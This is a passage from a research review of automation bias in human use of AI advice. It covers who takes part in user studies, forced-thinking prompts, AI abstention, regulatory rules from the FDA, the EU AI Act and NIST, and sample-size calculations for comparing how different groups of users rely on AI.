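The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement about how common automation bias is. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that only 12 of 41 papers tested the experts who were supposed to use the system. They then compared the studies that had looked for automation bias:

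- Five studies that found it had crowd workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.
- Two that found it tested experts on tasks that were not part of their work.
- Three that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it.
- Four that found none also tested experts on realistic tasks.

They give a total of nine studies with automation bias but describe ten. The pattern still suggests that experiments with crowd workers exaggerate over-reliance, perhaps because people who earn money by finishing quickly have little reason to check the AI's advice. However, many of the studies that found automation bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder. Expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias either, since wrong advice seems to have misled even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

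Most samples also come from a narrow set of countries. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 user studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs. Of the 107 studies that reported where participants came from, 87 (81%) had only participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. The other 99 studies did not report participants' countries, so the share across all 206 could be anywhere from 42% to 90%. Peters and Carman cite figures of 73% to 75% for research on human–computer and human–robot interaction.

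Of the 107 studies, 75 (70%) drew conclusions about users or people in general. Studies with only Western participants did so about as often (63 of 87) as studies with mixed samples (7 of 11). A study counted if it had even one such general sentence, so some of the 75 may have stated their limits elsewhere.

A narrow sample is a problem only if other people would respond differently. Peters and Carman give a reason to expect this for explanations. In psychological experiments, people from individualist cultures tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs and character, while people from collectivist cultures pointed more to roles, norms and circumstances. About 89% of the 206 studies tested explanations of the first kind, such as a learning app telling a pupil that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. An explanation of the second kind would be that the exercise suited most other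 pupils at that level. None of the studies compared how people respond to the two kinds, so it is unknown whether this cultural difference affects reliance on AI.

### Three ways a finding can fail to carry over

Suppose that a remedy, such as a warning, lowers over-reliance in one group from 60% to 45%. In a second group, any of the following could happen (the numbers are invented):

| Second group | Over-reliance without the remedy | Over-reliance with the remedy | Change |
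|---|---|---|---|
| Finding carries over fully | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Level differs | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Size of the effect differs | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Direction of the effect reverses | 60% | 70% | +10 points |

If only the level differs, the remedy is equally useful in both groups, but the first group's rate is a poor predictor of the second's. If the size of the remedy's effect differs, the remedy creates a gap between groups that used to be equal. If the direction of the effect reverses, giving the remedy to everyone harms the second group, and an average over both groups can hide the harm.

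Differences in level are the easiest to find, such as those between inexperienced and very experienced mammogram readers, or between West Point cadets and the young civilians who stood in for military officers. Sánchez considers the mammogram comparison strong within the experiment, but warns that the percentages do not transfer directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The groups could therefore rank in the same order in a hospital even if their rates were different.

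A difference between groups in the size or direction of a remedy's effect is an interaction effect, which is harder to establish than an average effect. Raees and Papangelis report that making people think harder and giving them a second opinion improved appropriate reliance, while showing examples or the AI's uncertainty had no effect. But they give only one overall result for each remedy, so readers can't tell which users it helped, and these results come almost entirely from novices.

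### Prompts that force people to think

One well-known remedy is to make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions, called cognitive forcing functions. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion; in another, they answered before seeing it and could then revise; in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

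Buçinca and colleagues studied 199 American crowd workers. For each picture of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, with an explanation, and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the cases. The researchers chose nutrition because experts such as judges and clinicians are difficult and expensive to recruit.

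They also split participants at the median on need for cognition, to check whether the prompts helped some people more than others. The table covers only the cases in which the AI was wrong:

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forced thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the AI's wrong ingredient** | | | |
| Everyone | 64% | 48% | −16 points |
| High need for cognition | 77% | 57% | −20 points |
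| Low need for cognition | 50% | 37% | −13 points |
| **Chose the right ingredient** | | | |
| Everyone | 8% | 27% | +19 points |
| High need for cognition | 8% | 29% | +21 points |
| Low need for cognition | 9% | 26% | +17 points |

The prompts reduced over-reliance but did not undo the harm of the wrong advice. People who worked without AI chose the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people with a high need for cognition benefited more. Over-reliance fell significantly only in that group, but this doesn't establish that the groups differ. The two falls differ by only 7 points, and the published tests imply a margin of error of about 21 points on that difference. In relative terms, over-reliance fell by 26% in both groups.

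The evidence that people with a high need for cognition benefit more is slightly stronger when answers count as correct only if they include both the right ingredient and the best replacement. By that measure, their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. But the difference between these gains could also be due to chance (p of about 0.15, calculated from the published tests).

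Surprisingly, the people who enjoyed thinking also over-relied more to begin with (77% against 50% for the others). The others were no better at finding the right ingredient. They more often chose a wrong one that the AI had not suggested (38% of cases against 16%), which doesn't count as over-reliance.

Across all cases, the prompts did not improve accuracy: people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% without the prompts to 67% with them, so people were also rejecting some good advice. People with a high need for cognition trusted the AI less and liked the system less when they had to use the prompts. If the prompts were optional, these people might be the first to turn them off, even though the prompts seemed to help them most.

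The standard way to measure reliance is to have people answer before they see the advice, which is also a forced-thinking prompt. Most published rates may therefore understate over-reliance on tools that show their advice at once. If the prompt helps some groups more than others, it could also distort comparisons between them.

Later tests of forced thinking have had mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation to try to make them think. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more.

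*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three techniques for forcing people to think failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues had been fairly confident that their own results would apply broadly, because experts making critical decisions also use mental shortcuts. The psychiatric experiment gives reason to doubt that those results apply so broadly, at least for hard predictions.

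Three experiments now suggest that forced thinking or explanations help people with a high need for cognition more than others. Together, they make a real difference between these groups more plausible than the 2021 data did alone. These interventions are currently the best candidate for a remedy that helps some groups more than others, though their average benefit also seems to depend on the task.

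### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

Another remedy is abstention, where the AI gives no advice when its advice would probably be wrong or of little use. This should improve the advice that remains, but people may respond differently to an adviser that is sometimes silent. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this response in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, an online experiment whose results pointed in the same direction as those of an earlier pilot with 113 people.

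Participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants answered, saw the AI's message and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they were right. The experiment went as follows:

1. Half of the participants read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. The other half read that it would advise on every decision.
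2. On the first two decisions, everyone received good advice.
3. On two of the next four, chosen at random, the first group saw the message "No advice available." The second group saw a recommendation for one of the two good options, even if they had already chosen the other.
4. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice to switch to a good option that they had not chosen. The researchers counted how often people switched.

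The researchers analysed data from 455 people. They classed the 115 who rated their own financial skills highest as experts, though these people were not finance professionals.

| Share who switched on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

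Abstention had a significantly different effect on the two groups (p = 0.016 with statistical controls and 0.027 without). Averaged over all 455 people, the two changes almost exactly cancelled out. A company that tested abstention on a mixed group of customers and looked only at the average would probably conclude that it had no effect.

This is the closest case to a reversal, but the evidence for one is incomplete. The fall among other users could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 3. The rise among self-rated experts is borderline significant on its own (p is about 0.07 without controls and 0.04 with them, calculated from the published models). The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the groups respond differently than that abstention makes less confident users less likely to take advice.

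Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted advice about equally often in both conditions before the first abstention (61% and 57%), but afterwards they accepted it 67% of the time if the AI sometimes abstained and 41% if it always advised.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since confident people have to weigh each recommendation against their own view. Self-rated experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale), while other users reported no difference. But in their model, reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points, so most of the rise has some other cause.

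The comparison may also have made constant advice look worse than it is. People in that condition were sometimes told to replace a good answer with another that was no better, which could itself be irritating. The researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they tested this only among the self-rated experts in one condition, so they could have missed an effect.

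The experiment did not test over-reliance, because all of the advice was good. Self-rated experts were more often correct in their final answers when the AI sometimes abstained, but if some of its advice had been wrong, it might also have misled them more often. The researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the instructions about when the AI would advise. A real product would have such users, and they might mistake its silence for a fault.

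The relevant trait was confidence rather than ability. When the researchers measured expertise by the accuracy of people's first answers instead of by self-rating, the difference between groups disappeared. Wolczynski and colleagues expect doctors and other professionals to respond like their self-rated experts, because professionals are usually confident too. This is reasonable, but professionals also have more at stake, work with a system for months and often learn how their cases turned out. A 15-minute experiment on household finance can't show how those differences would change the result.

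### From students and crowd workers to overseers

Developers and organisations often argue that an AI system is safe because a person will check its output. An experiment with crowd workers or students can show that some people miss an AI's errors, and sometimes why, but not what share of errors the actual checkers would catch.

It is unclear whether an experiment with crowd workers or students would understate or overstate how well professionals catch AI errors. Crowd workers in a hurry may miss errors that a nurse responsible for a patient would catch. But computing students may know more than the nurse about how AI fails. Participants in a short test may also stay more alert than staff near the end of a long shift, especially if the experiment includes far more errors than staff would see at work.

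People can also catch an error without correcting it. With forced thinking, Buçinca and colleagues' participants rejected the AI's wrong ingredient about half the time but found the right one in only 27% of cases. This result would be more reassuring for an overseer who only has to refer doubtful cases to someone else than for one who has to supply the correct answer.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) is a good example of how to state such limits. Its 56 participants came from the Politecnico di Milano, a technical university. Most were computing students, three-quarters were men, and the average age was 24. Each watched seven short videos, saw an answer about the order of events that supposedly came from an AI, and rated their trust in the system. They then chose what they would do on a similar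 task in future.

Across 392 choices, participants said they would use the AI and verify its output in 59%, refuse its help in 29% and hand over the task completely in 12%. When the same person trusted the AI one point more than usual on a five-point scale, their odds of choosing to hand over more control were about 15 times higher. Even when trust was high, participants chose to verify or refuse 79% of the time.

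Chiatti and colleagues are careful not to cite that last figure as evidence that human oversight works. They measured only intended delegation, so nobody had to verify anything. A student who plans to check an answer may not do so, or may miss the mistake. They say they deliberately started with people familiar with AI, and they plan to extend the approach to people with different levels of experience.

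In one of their exploratory results, the odds of choosing to hand over more control rose by about 22% with each successive video, which would roughly triple them over seven videos. Trust did not rise. Participants may have been learning the task, getting comfortable with the AI or getting tired, and the study can't separate these explanations. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that good intentions last. A reviewer who handles hundreds of cases a week might settle into a stable routine or check less and less.

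The participants were also volunteers, and only 56 of the 101 people who signed up completed the study. Researchers can reweight a sample to match a workforce by age or sex, but this sample would still consist of students rather than people who review an AI's output for a living.

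## Rules that call for testing with representative users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives makers of medical devices guidance on testing with the people who will use a product, rather than with whoever is easy to recruit. The main document is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which the agency revised in August 2026. Two other instruments cover AI in general. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

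| | FDA guidance | EU AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 14 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No, though a related quality regulation is | Yes, for high-risk systems, once the duties apply | No |
| Who does the testing? | The manufacturer | The provider, usually the developer | Any organisation that adopts the framework |
| Does it call for participants from each user group? | Yes, at least 15 from each | No | Participants should represent "the relevant population" |
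| Does it call for a measure of reliance on wrong output? | Not specifically | Not specifically | No |

### How FDA separates user groups

The FDA treats groups of users as distinct if they do different tasks with a device, or if their characteristics would probably affect how they interact with it. Children and adults are distinct groups, and so are health professionals and lay people. Manufacturers should also consider education, literacy, sensory or physical impairments, and occupational specialty. Users who differ in knowledge or experience are also distinct groups if those differences could lead to different errors.

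By this definition, trainee and specialist radiologists could well be separate groups for software that marks mammograms, and blind and sighted people would be separate groups for an app that reads medicine labels. Men and women probably would not be separate groups unless there was evidence that they used the device differently.

FDA also says that test participants should live in the United States, because medical practice, units of measurement and language differ elsewhere, though it considers exceptions. Participants should receive the same training as real users, with a gap before the test because people forget. The manufacturer's employees should not take part unless they are the only users.

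These are recommendations. At a July 2026 town hall, recorded in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that no type of device is automatically exempt from human factors work or automatically subject to it. The quality regulation, however, is binding. Manufacturers subject to its design rules must set usability requirements for a device and then follow their own procedures to decide when to test it with users.

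Since 1 August 2026, FDA has sorted submissions into three categories, and it expects the results of a new user test only in the third. In one of its examples of the first category, a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but does not change the interface. The manufacturer needs to send only a conclusion and a short summary about human factors.

That makes more sense for finding confusing buttons than for assessing reliance. A new algorithm makes different mistakes, and users who learned to catch the old ones may miss the new ones. If mistakes become rarer, users may also check less. The manufacturer might have to show that the new algorithm is accurate, but that wouldn't show how doctors respond when it is wrong.

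The current version of the main guidance, FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), seems to have kept the rules on participants. The consultancy Research Collective lists three changes: new definitions, a shorter section on documentation, and the removal of an outline for reports. None of these concerns the number of participants. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also says that FDA still expects testing with people from each distinct user group.

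### What the test must show

In a validation test at the end of development, participants use the final design in realistic conditions and perform every "critical task", meaning any task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. The results should show no errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent. Observers record what participants do because users often don't notice their own errors.

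Following a wrong AI output could count as such an error. FDA's 2016 definition covers an action that the manufacturer didn't expect, that led to a result the user didn't expect, and that could cause harm, as long as device failure wasn't the only cause. If a manufacturer expects doctors to catch its software's mistakes, a doctor who misses one seems to fit this definition. Under-reliance can count too. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores an overheating warning because the device has given so many false alarms.

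A test can reveal over-reliance only if some of the AI's outputs are wrong. FDA asks manufacturers to consider rare situations in which an error could cause serious harm. These situations could include wrong AI output, but FDA doesn't specify how many wrong outputs to include or ask for the share that users follow. It states that the test is not meant to measure how often errors happen. When an error occurs, the manufacturer should find the cause and change the design.

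This approach works well when a hose fits the wrong socket, because a different connector makes the mistake impossible. Over-reliance rarely has such a fix. A warning that stops people from following wrong advice may also stop them from following right advice, as the forced-thinking prompts seem to have done in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. To choose between two designs, a manufacturer would need to know how often each leads people to follow wrong advice and how often it leads them to reject right advice.

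### What 15 people can show

FDA supports its minimum of 15 with an experiment by Laura Faulkner (2003), who had 60 people with varying computer experience use a piece of software. She then drew 100 random samples at each of several sizes to see how many of the known problems a smaller test would have found. Samples of five people found 86% of the problems on average, but one found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Samples of 30 raised the average by only about two percentage points.

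These figures depend on how common the problems are. If a problem affects a share p of users, and participants are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 runs into it is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

| Share of users affected | Chance that a test with 15 people reveals the problem |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 30% | 99.5% |

The formula gives Faulkner's average of 97% if every problem affects about a fifth of users, so the problems in her software seem to have been fairly common. A test with 15 people has about a 20% chance of missing a problem that affects one user in ten, and reducing that chance to 5% would take 29 people. FDA acknowledges that the formula doesn't fit real problems exactly, because people differ in how likely they are to encounter each one.

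A test in which none of the 15 participants makes an error also doesn't show that errors are rare. If the true error rate were 18%, there would still be a 5% chance of that result (0.82¹⁵ = 0.05).

The minimum is even less suitable for comparing groups. In the aircraft experiment, the West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in about 8% of cases and the young civilians in about 18%. Suppose a manufacturer tested 15 people from each group and gave each person one wrong recommendation. The test would probably show that over-reliance occurs in both groups, since the chance of at least one error is 71% for the cadets and 95% for the civilians. But a typical result would be one error among the cadets and three among the civilians, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if no cadet erred, at least five of the 15 civilians would have to err for the difference to be statistically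 significant.

FDA chose 15 people per group for finding design flaws, so these limits are not a fault in the guidance. But a successful test of that size does not show that the groups rely on a device equally well, which would take far larger samples to establish.

### FDA's approach to AI

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI comes closer to addressing reliance. FDA asks manufacturers to consider the performance of the "human-AI team" and not just the model. For software that helps doctors interpret images, this usually means a reader study, in which doctors interpret images with and without the software. FDA also warns that users may struggle to check an AI's recommendations, especially if they have little training in interpreting such output or must act quickly.

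The draft also covers user groups, but only to a limited extent. Manufacturers should plan to analyse results by patients' sex, age, race and other traits, and by the user's skill level "when relevant". They need enough data for a statistically reliable result for a subgroup only if they make a specific claim about that subgroup.

In the draft's recommendations on performance and usability testing, FDA doesn't ask for a separate measure of how often users follow wrong outputs. A reader study mainly tests whether doctors do at least as well with the software as without it. This net effect can hide the harm from wrong advice, as in Yu and colleagues' chest X-ray data.

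Manufacturers could often get the missing figure from data they already have. If the same doctors read the same images with and without the software, the manufacturer can count how often doctors who were right without it switched to its answer when it was wrong, then split the count by the doctors' experience. With few wrong outputs, the estimate would be rough, but it would take almost no extra work.

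Henry and Forton (2026), who advise manufacturers on human factors at Emergo by UL, interpret the draft more broadly in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*. They think a risk analysis should consider over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias. A manufacturer could do this by listing over-reliance as a hazard and adding a confidence score to the display, without measuring whether the score helps.

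Some medical AI falls outside these rules. Under American law, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Two of them are that the software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, and that it must be intended to let professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The latter criterion concerns intended reliance, which may differ from actual reliance. A tired junior doctor may accept a recommendation without reading the reasons, even if the software displays them.

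### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider must enable the deployer's overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

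Awareness is a weak safeguard. Most of the blind Twitter users MacLeod and colleagues interviewed looked for ways to make wrong captions fit, despite a warning. A provider could arguably meet the awareness duty with training material or an on-screen notice. Article 14 doesn't require the provider to check whether overseers then catch more errors, or whether some groups catch fewer than others.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person accepted 40% of wrong matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 16%. But a lookalike who fools one person will probably fool the other, so the share both accept would be between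 16% and 40%.

Two other articles mention groups of people. As adopted in 2024, Article 9 requires providers, when managing risks, to consider the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect the deployer to have. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 13 requires instructions that describe the oversight measures and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people it will be used on.

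Only the first of these duties clearly concerns the people who receive the AI's advice, while the others mostly protect the people the AI affects. For example, the instructions for a hiring system might have to disclose that it is less accurate for older applicants, but not that junior recruiters miss more of its mistakes than senior recruiters do.

The Act arguably does require tests of reliance. Article 9 obliges providers to test high-risk systems against metrics chosen in advance, to ensure that they meet the Act's requirements for such systems. One of those requirements is effective oversight under Article 14, and oversight can hardly be effective if overseers accept most wrong outputs. This reading is reasonable, but none of the three articles specifies a measure of reliance, an acceptable rate or which users to test. Providers can therefore interpret the duty quite narrowly.

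Another difficulty is that the legal division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The provider has the awareness duty, but the deployer decides how much training overseers get and how many cases they handle per hour. A provider could test its system with rested, well-trained staff and get a good result that wouldn't hold for a deployer whose overseers have a heavy workload.

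The 2024 Act would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The consolidated text now includes the resulting amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposed timetable, providers may not have to meet the duties until then.

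### NIST's framework

Under Measure 2.2 of NIST's framework, evaluations that involve human subjects should meet the applicable requirements, including those that protect participants, and should be "representative of the relevant population". myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.2 Evaluations involving human subjects meet applicable requirements* reproduces the measure.

Measure 2.2 applies only if an organisation runs an evaluation with human subjects, and it doesn't specify which population is relevant. Human subjects can be people who try out a system or people whose data the evaluators use. A hospital that tested diagnostic software on the records of a representative set of patients could therefore claim to have followed the measure without observing any doctors using the software.

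NIST's guidance on generative AI is more specific about users. It suggests checking that participants in structured public feedback exercises represent the diverse groups who use the system in practice (myctrl.tools, *MP-1.2-002 Verify that data or benchmarks used in risk measurement*). However, such exercises mainly collect opinions, which are a poor guide to reliance.

NIST's *Measure* recommends that organisations following the framework start by measuring their most significant AI risks and document any they can't or won't measure. An organisation could therefore leave reliance unmeasured, but if it had identified over-reliance as a risk, it should at least record that choice. NIST is currently updating the framework.

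NIST's own testing also shows that an evaluation can involve people without measuring reliance. A pilot described in NIST (2025) combined tests of AI models, deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and field tests with human users. Evaluators collected experts' judgments and the users' perceptions. Those perceptions may help explain how a system performs, but they don't show how often users acted on its mistakes.

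### What developers publish

There is little public evidence that developers of general-purpose AI models test whether reliance differs between user groups. They may run such tests without publishing the results, but neither FDA's guidance nor NIST's framework requires them to run or publish them. FDA's review covers few of the chatbots that people ask for advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, but apparently none that uses generative AI.

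Makers of authorised devices may not publish much about reliance either. For most devices, a public summary accompanies FDA's decision. The 2025 draft lists what the summary should contain for an AI device, including the type of model, the data used to develop and test it, the demographics of the people in that data, and the statistical confidence of its predictions. The list doesn't include how users responded when the device was wrong. A hospital choosing between two products could therefore learn which patients each was tested on, but not whether its junior doctors would be more likely to follow one product's mistakes than the other's.

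## When to compare groups, and how many people it takes

The rules rarely require developers to measure reliance separately for each group of users, so developers have to decide whether it is worth doing. A comparison costs money, and a badly planned one can miss a real difference or suggest one that doesn't exist.

### Reasons to test groups separately

An average can hide a group that is doing badly. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give the example of a system tested on 90 cases from one group and 10 from another. If it gets all 90 right and all 10 wrong, its overall accuracy is 90%. Averages can also hide differences in reliance. In the abstention experiment, self-rated experts and everyone else changed in opposite directions, and the average barely moved.

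However, an average is enough if the groups behave alike, or if the developer would do the same thing regardless of the difference. For example, a company that plans to add source links for everyone gains little from learning that one group needs them slightly more. Splitting the results can also only show differences between groups that someone thought to record.

Another reason concerns human oversight. A hospital that says its software is safe because nurses check the output is making a claim about those nurses. Barocas and colleagues point out that a laboratory test of a system leaves out how its operator behaves. Testing crowd workers instead of the nurses doesn't solve this, since the young civilians in the aircraft experiment were a poor guide to how the cadets behaved.

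But this is an argument for testing the actual overseers, which doesn't always require a comparison. Testing one group also takes far fewer people. If nurses follow about 18% of wrong advice, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 0.10² = 57 trials with wrong advice. About 21 nurses doing five such trials each would be enough, after allowing for the similarity between one nurse's answers. The hospital needs a comparison only if it has several kinds of overseers and must decide, for example, whether trainees can check the output alone.

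### Objections to group testing

Cost is the most obvious objection to comparing groups, and the calculations below show that it is often a good one. Developers can reduce the cost by testing only two or three groups they have reason to worry about. They can also reanalyse data they already have, such as data from the reader studies that medical device makers run.

Testing many groups also produces false findings. If no real differences exist, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). A joke on the blog Data Colada describes a researcher who gets a disappointing result, splits the participants by their fathers' ages and finds something significant. The remedy is to name a few comparisons in advance and treat any others as ideas for the next study.

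Some people worry that comparing groups encourages stereotyping. If a test found that older employees followed more wrong advice, a manager might stop all older employees from reviewing AI output, including those who are better at it than their younger colleagues. Barocas and colleagues add that guessing people's group from how they look can stigmatise them. Evaluators can avoid guessing by asking participants which group they belong to, and can reduce the risk of stereotyping by looking for the cause of a difference. If older employees miss errors because the print is small, the company should enlarge the print.

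Privacy is harder to deal with. A results table with a row for two blind employees could reveal how each of them performed, and some people may object to the evaluation altogether. Evaluators can make the questions optional, collect only what they need and combine very small groups, but combining groups hides the results of those that are easiest to overlook.

People within a group vary. Barocas and colleagues write that "no group is a monolith", and in the experiments in Germany and China, advice-taking varied far more within each country than between them. If two groups' average reliance differs by 0.3 standard deviations and you pick one person at random from each, the person from the less reliant group will be the more reliant of the two about 42% of the time. Group membership is therefore a poor way to judge an individual, but it can still matter to an organisation that serves many people.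 If two groups each receive 10,000 pieces of wrong advice, and follow 18% and 8% of them, the first group will make 1,000 more mistakes.

### Labels and causes

Age, gender and nationality are easy to record, but they usually matter for reliance only because they are linked to something else. Four likely causes have come up repeatedly in the experiments:

| Likely cause | How to measure it | A label that often stands in for it |
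|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | accuracy without AI | job title, years of experience |
| Ability to check the answer | whether the person can verify it, and how long that takes | disability |
| Language | the language the person uses with the system, and how well they understand it | nationality |
| Knowledge of AI | questions about the system's limitations | age, education |

There is better evidence that appropriate reliance varies with skill and the ability to check the AI's answers than with general knowledge of AI. Evaluators should measure skill on different cases from those they use to measure reliance, because otherwise regression to the mean can distort the link between the two.

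A difference in reliance can be much easier to detect if evaluators group people by what causes it. Suppose that people who can't check an AI's answers follow 30% of its wrong advice, and people who can check follow 10%. If 60% of older users and 40% of younger users can't check, the older group will follow 22% of wrong advice and the younger group 18%. By the formula in the next part, detecting this 4-point gap between age groups would take about 1,570 independent trials per group, compared with 59 for the 20-point gap between people who can and can't check.

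There are still reasons to record labels such as race or gender. Barocas and colleagues note that some of the most disadvantaged groups in society are defined by these labels, so an evaluation that ignores them can't show whether those groups are worse off. A difference between labelled groups may also reflect a cause that nobody thought to measure. Combinations of labels matter too. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which commercial software that classified people's gender from their faces made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Similarly, trainees who work in a second language might have more trouble relying on AI appropriately than trainees overall or second-language speakers overall.

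A sensible compromise is to group people by a likely cause of differences in reliance, record a few labels for each person, and check whether the labels still predict reliance among people who are alike on that cause. If they do, the differences probably have another cause too.

### Comparing two groups

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and plan for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the size they expect. The second figure is the study's power. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent trials needed in each group is:

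n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 comes from the convention of 5% significance and 0.842 from the convention of 80% power. Health researchers used the same formula to plan a trial of phone messages for pregnant women, described in *Maternal health service utilization in the Jimma Zone, Ethiopia*.

The civilians and cadets in the aircraft experiment followed about 18% and 8% of wrong advice. To detect a difference of that size:

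n = 7.85 × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.10² = 174 wrong-advice trials per group

If each person received only one piece of wrong advice, this would take 174 people per group. Giving each person more trials reduces the number of people, but not in proportion, because someone who follows one wrong answer is more likely to follow the next. The correction is called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for students taught in the same seminar group, and it works equally well for answers from the same person:

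design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation among one person's answers. With five trials each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The study then needs 174 × 1.8 = 313 trials, or about 63 people, per group.

| Wrong-advice trials per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 174 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 49 |
| 20 | 42 |

Each group needs at least 35 people, however many trials each person completes. A higher correlation raises the number needed. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.2, each group would need 91 people completing five trials each. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation.

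These numbers include only trials with wrong advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a person has to judge about 50 cases to see five errors. Planting extra errors shortens the test but makes the AI in the test less accurate than the real one.

The formula also treats the chosen errors as the only ones of interest. If everyone sees the same five wrong answers, a study can show that the groups differ on those five but may still be a poor guide to other errors, however many people take part. It is better to draw each person's cases from a larger pool and use a statistical model that allows for differences between cases as well as between people.

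Smaller differences take more people to detect. Detecting the gap between students and the most experienced doctors in the ear-infection experiment (58% against 47%) takes about 320 trials per group, or 115 people with five trials each, and few studies of clinicians are that large. Only trials where the person's first answer was right count, so each participant would have to see more than five pieces of wrong advice.

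Showing that two groups are alike is even harder. A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. Suppose a hospital wants evidence that trainees and specialists differ by less than 5 percentage points in how often they follow wrong advice, and both groups in fact follow it 10% of the time. A standard equivalence test would need about 617 trials per group, or 222 people per group with five trials each.

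### Comparing the effect of a remedy

It takes far more people to find out whether a remedy works better for one group than for another. Suppose a warning cuts over-reliance from 30% to 20% among experienced users, but only from 30% to 25% among new users. The study has four cells, because each group has some people who see the warning and some who don't. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two reductions, which is 10 − 5 = 5 points. Each cell needs:

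n = 7.85 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells) ÷ (difference between the reductions)²

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.05² = 2,410 trials

Four cells make 9,640 trials. With five trials per person and a design effect of 1.8, the study needs about 3,470 people.

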